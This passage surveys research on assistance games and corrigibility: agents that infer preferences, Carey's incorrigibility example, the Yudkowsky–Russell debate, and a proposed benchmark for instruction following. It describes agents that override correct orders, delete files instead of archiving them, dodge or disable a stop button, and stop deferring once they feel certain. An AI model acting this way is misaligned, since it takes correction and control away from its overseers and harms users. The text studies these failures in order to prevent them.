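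If an agent that infers a person's preferences has a correct model of that person, it does at least as well as an agent that always obeys. Pure obedience is optimal only if the person always gives the best order. Suppose a worker has asked for double-sided copies 50 times and then types "single-sided" by accident. An agent that has learned the worker's preferences can catch the mistake and print double-sided copies anyway. Its whole advantage comes from disobeying in cases like this, because when it follows an order, it does no better than an obedient agent would.

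The result changes if the agent's model lacks something that the person cares about. Suppose there are three printers. One is fast and cheap, one is slow and expensive, and the third is in between. The worker chooses the third because it is in a locked room and the budget is confidential. If the agent's model covers only speed and price, no way of weighting them makes the third printer the best choice, so the agent concludes that the worker made a mistake and sends the budget to a different printer.

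In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that agents lacking some of the relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than an obedient agent would have. Agents with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a purely obedient agent. An extra feature gives the agent one more way to see an order as sensible, so designers should prefer too many features to too few.

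A wrong assumption about how often the person makes mistakes does less damage, at least to an agent that uses only the orders and no prior. Such an agent acts the same whatever error rate it assumes, because changing the rate scales all the inferred preferences up or down together. If the agent also uses a prior, the assumed rate can change its actions, as β can in goal recognition.

Their proposed safeguard is a trial period:

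1. The agent obeys the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them.
2. For each order, it checks whether some set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice.
3. If too many orders fail the check, it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying.
4. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own inferences.

In the simulations, this agent did better than the unguarded one when features were missing and equally well when none were missing. But a trial period can reveal only what matters during that period. If confidentiality affects one order in 50, there is an 82 percent chance that it affects none of the first ten.

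### Errors that the agent cannot see

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which concerns cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), describes a second way the safeguard can fail. The agent may not distinguish between two actions that the person considers very different. In an office, its model might treat archiving a file and deleting it as the same action, "remove". The worker archives ten files, the agent correctly predicts "remove" each time, and after the trial period ends, the agent deletes files instead of archiving them.

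Carey's main example is a sign error in the agent's code. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is always worth 1. In one case out of ten, a bug makes the agent calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty agent values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the person orders.

The bug coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. No other case yields more than 2, so the person loses on average. A stop button doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the agent treats the order to stop only as evidence about θ, and continuing seems better under both values of θ.

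If the button overrides the agent, the person can order the safe action and press the button when the agent does something else. This yields 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, averaging 0.9. But if the agent finds a route that avoids the button, the large losses return. Carey also considers rewarding the agent for shutting down, but then an agent without the bug shuts itself down too.

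The off-switch theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the agent has the right model. Carey's faulty agent is uncertain about θ but gives zero probability to its formula being wrong, much as a goal recognizer with a closed list gives zero probability to an unlisted goal. Making the agent uncertain about its formula as well might not fix this. Carey argues that reasoning about everything that could be wrong takes far too much computation, so designers will use shortcuts, and the shortcuts can contain errors too.

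Carey instead recommends a small shutdown module that people can check line by line and that works even if the rest of the agent is faulty. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of dedicated values can guarantee an agent accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game.

### An agent that has finished learning

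In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about the goal only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the drafts example, the agent could disable the switch and read every file before deciding. If it learns the truth, this is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, compared with 1.6 for deferring to a worker who errs 20 percent of the time.

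The worker benefits in this case because the agent learns the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains why Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the general problem fatal. An agent might be certain that people want the universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the color. If its makers try to shut it down, it doesn't need to comply in order to learn more. It can ask for their favorite color, and once they answer "red", it has no further reason to heed their objections.

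Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied that an agent could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out all the others from the start. He also argued that if the goal it learns is slightly wrong but still gives people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they are probably much better off than without the agent. His last reply was that nobody needs to stop the agent if continuing to observe is completely harmless, and that if observing might do harm, the agent has a reason to ask.

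Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. The agent can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to settle on a goal far from what they really want.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement seems to depend on whether the agent's model of people can be wrong in a way that no evidence will correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem partly supports Yudkowsky, because a wrong assumption about how people turn wishes into actions can go uncorrected however much the agent observes. The theorem doesn't show that the resulting error has to be large, and his conclusion also depends on that.

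A milder version of the problem could affect ordinary assistants. After two years with the same worker, an agent will rarely be surprised, so if it asks only when in doubt, it will rarely ask. But a rule that requires it to get approval before deleting shared files still applies even when it has no doubts.

### Assistance games at a larger scale

Most early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with over 10^400, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the player sees the blueprint of the house. Each correct block adds a point to their shared score, and each wrong one subtracts a point.

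A standard learning method barely worked because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could give it a reason to keep the player from acting.

The new method, AssistanceZero, separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The program then simulates possible sequences of moves and picks one that does well under these predictions. Because the network predicts one position at a time, the program never has to list the possible complete houses.

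The assistant also needs a realistic model of the player. Simulated players that planned almost perfectly finished about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 percent. The best simulated players combined planning with imitating five people recorded over 18 sessions.

With such a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 percent and saved the player only four actions. Sixteen people then played with both assistants and a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed similar ones without further prompting.

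This is good evidence that an agent can act sensibly when there are far more possible goals than a program could list, but weak evidence about safety, because a wrong block is easy to remove and no part of the house is off limits. The study didn't test whether the assistant would let itself be switched off, and the comparison didn't include full training on human ratings, the usual method for chatbots.

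*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a few possible readings of a request and simulates the user's answer under each to decide whether a question is worth asking.

On cooking tasks in a simulated household, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's unstated preferences. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked. However, the users were simulated, and REVOIR still failed to satisfy over 40 percent of their preferences.

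In a separate question-answering test, ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when the researchers gave them more time to reason. They seemed to use the extra time to improve their answers instead of considering whether they had understood the question.

### A test for instruction following

To find out whether plan recognition makes agents better aligned, researchers could compare three agents that use the same language model, product and tools:

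1. A literal agent carries out the words and reports any step it can't do.
2. A second agent infers the goal and plan, states its probabilities, and has to act without asking.
3. A third agent makes the same inferences but may also ask questions, each at a fixed price.

The difference between the first two agents shows the effect of inference, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of asking questions. A fourth agent that takes instructions literally but may ask questions would be a useful addition. If it did as well as the third agent, asking questions would account for the third agent's performance, and inference would be unnecessary.

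The instructions should come from real people. Before typing anything, each person would write down the goal, the steps they would allow and the steps they would forbid. This keeps the agent's behavior from influencing what they later say they wanted. Each instruction also needs a matched case that calls for a different response, because a test with only mistaken users can't detect an agent that "corrects" people who are right:

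| Kind | Example | Matched case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Print twelve copies", with twelve people invited | Fifteen people invited, but the worker wants exactly twelve |
| Ambiguous | "Print the budget", with two versions in the folder | The same words, with one version in the folder |
| Mistaken speaker | "Use the printer upstairs", which has jammed | The same words, just after the worker cleared the jam |
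| Unlisted goal | "Print page 3 at poster size", for a wall display that the agent hasn't considered | The same words, for a meeting that is on its list |

A language model can write its own list of goals, so the researchers would need pilot runs to find goals that it usually misses.

Four measures would cover the main ways to succeed or fail:

- Goal accuracy is the share of instructions for which the agent's most probable goal matches the one the person wrote down. When the goal is unlisted, "none of these" counts as correct. The literal agent has no score here, so researchers would also record how often each agent brings about the written goal.
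- Calibration compares stated probabilities with results. If an agent says 95 percent and is right 70 percent of the time, the gap is 25 points, and its average squared error (the Brier score) is about 0.27. Saying 70 percent would lower the score to 0.21.
- Overreach is the share of runs with at least one action outside what the person allowed.
- Needless questions are those whose answer was already available or would not have changed what the agent did. Researchers can check the second condition by rerunning the agent with each plausible answer.

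*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the answer shifts probability toward the true goal. This score would help identify informative questions, but an answer can change the agent's beliefs without changing what it should do. A test that penalizes needless questions should also count the times the agent acted on a wrong guess without asking. Otherwise, an agent could avoid every penalty by never asking anything.

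To measure success and questions together, researchers could follow Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and subtract a penalty for each clarifying question from the score for the result, then repeat the calculation with penalties of different sizes. They should leave overreach out of this calculation, because finishing more tasks doesn't make up for deleting something without permission.

The approach would pass if the second agent did better than the literal one on ambiguous and mistaken instructions, did no worse on clear instructions and the matched cases, and overreached no more often. The third agent should improve on the second while asking few needless questions. When the goal is unlisted, it should be less confident and ask more often.

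Plan recognition would fail the test if the agent stayed confident when the right goal was missing from those it considered, or if it overruled correct speakers about as often as it helped mistaken ones. The worst result would be if the agent overreached more as it identified goals more accurately, because improving its goal recognition would then make it more dangerous.

The overall result also depends on the mix of instructions. If 80 percent of real instructions are clear, losing 5 points on those cancels a gain of 20 points on the rest. Detecting rare harms also requires a large test. Researchers would need about 1,100 separate runs per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in overreach from 2 to 4 percent.

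In some additional runs, the person should say "stop" partway through, without explaining why. According to the off-switch argument, an agent that weighs its options this way will be least willing to stop when it is most confident. If the agents do continue more often when they state high confidence, designers can't rely on uncertainty to keep them correctable and will need a stop command that works regardless of the agent's confidence.
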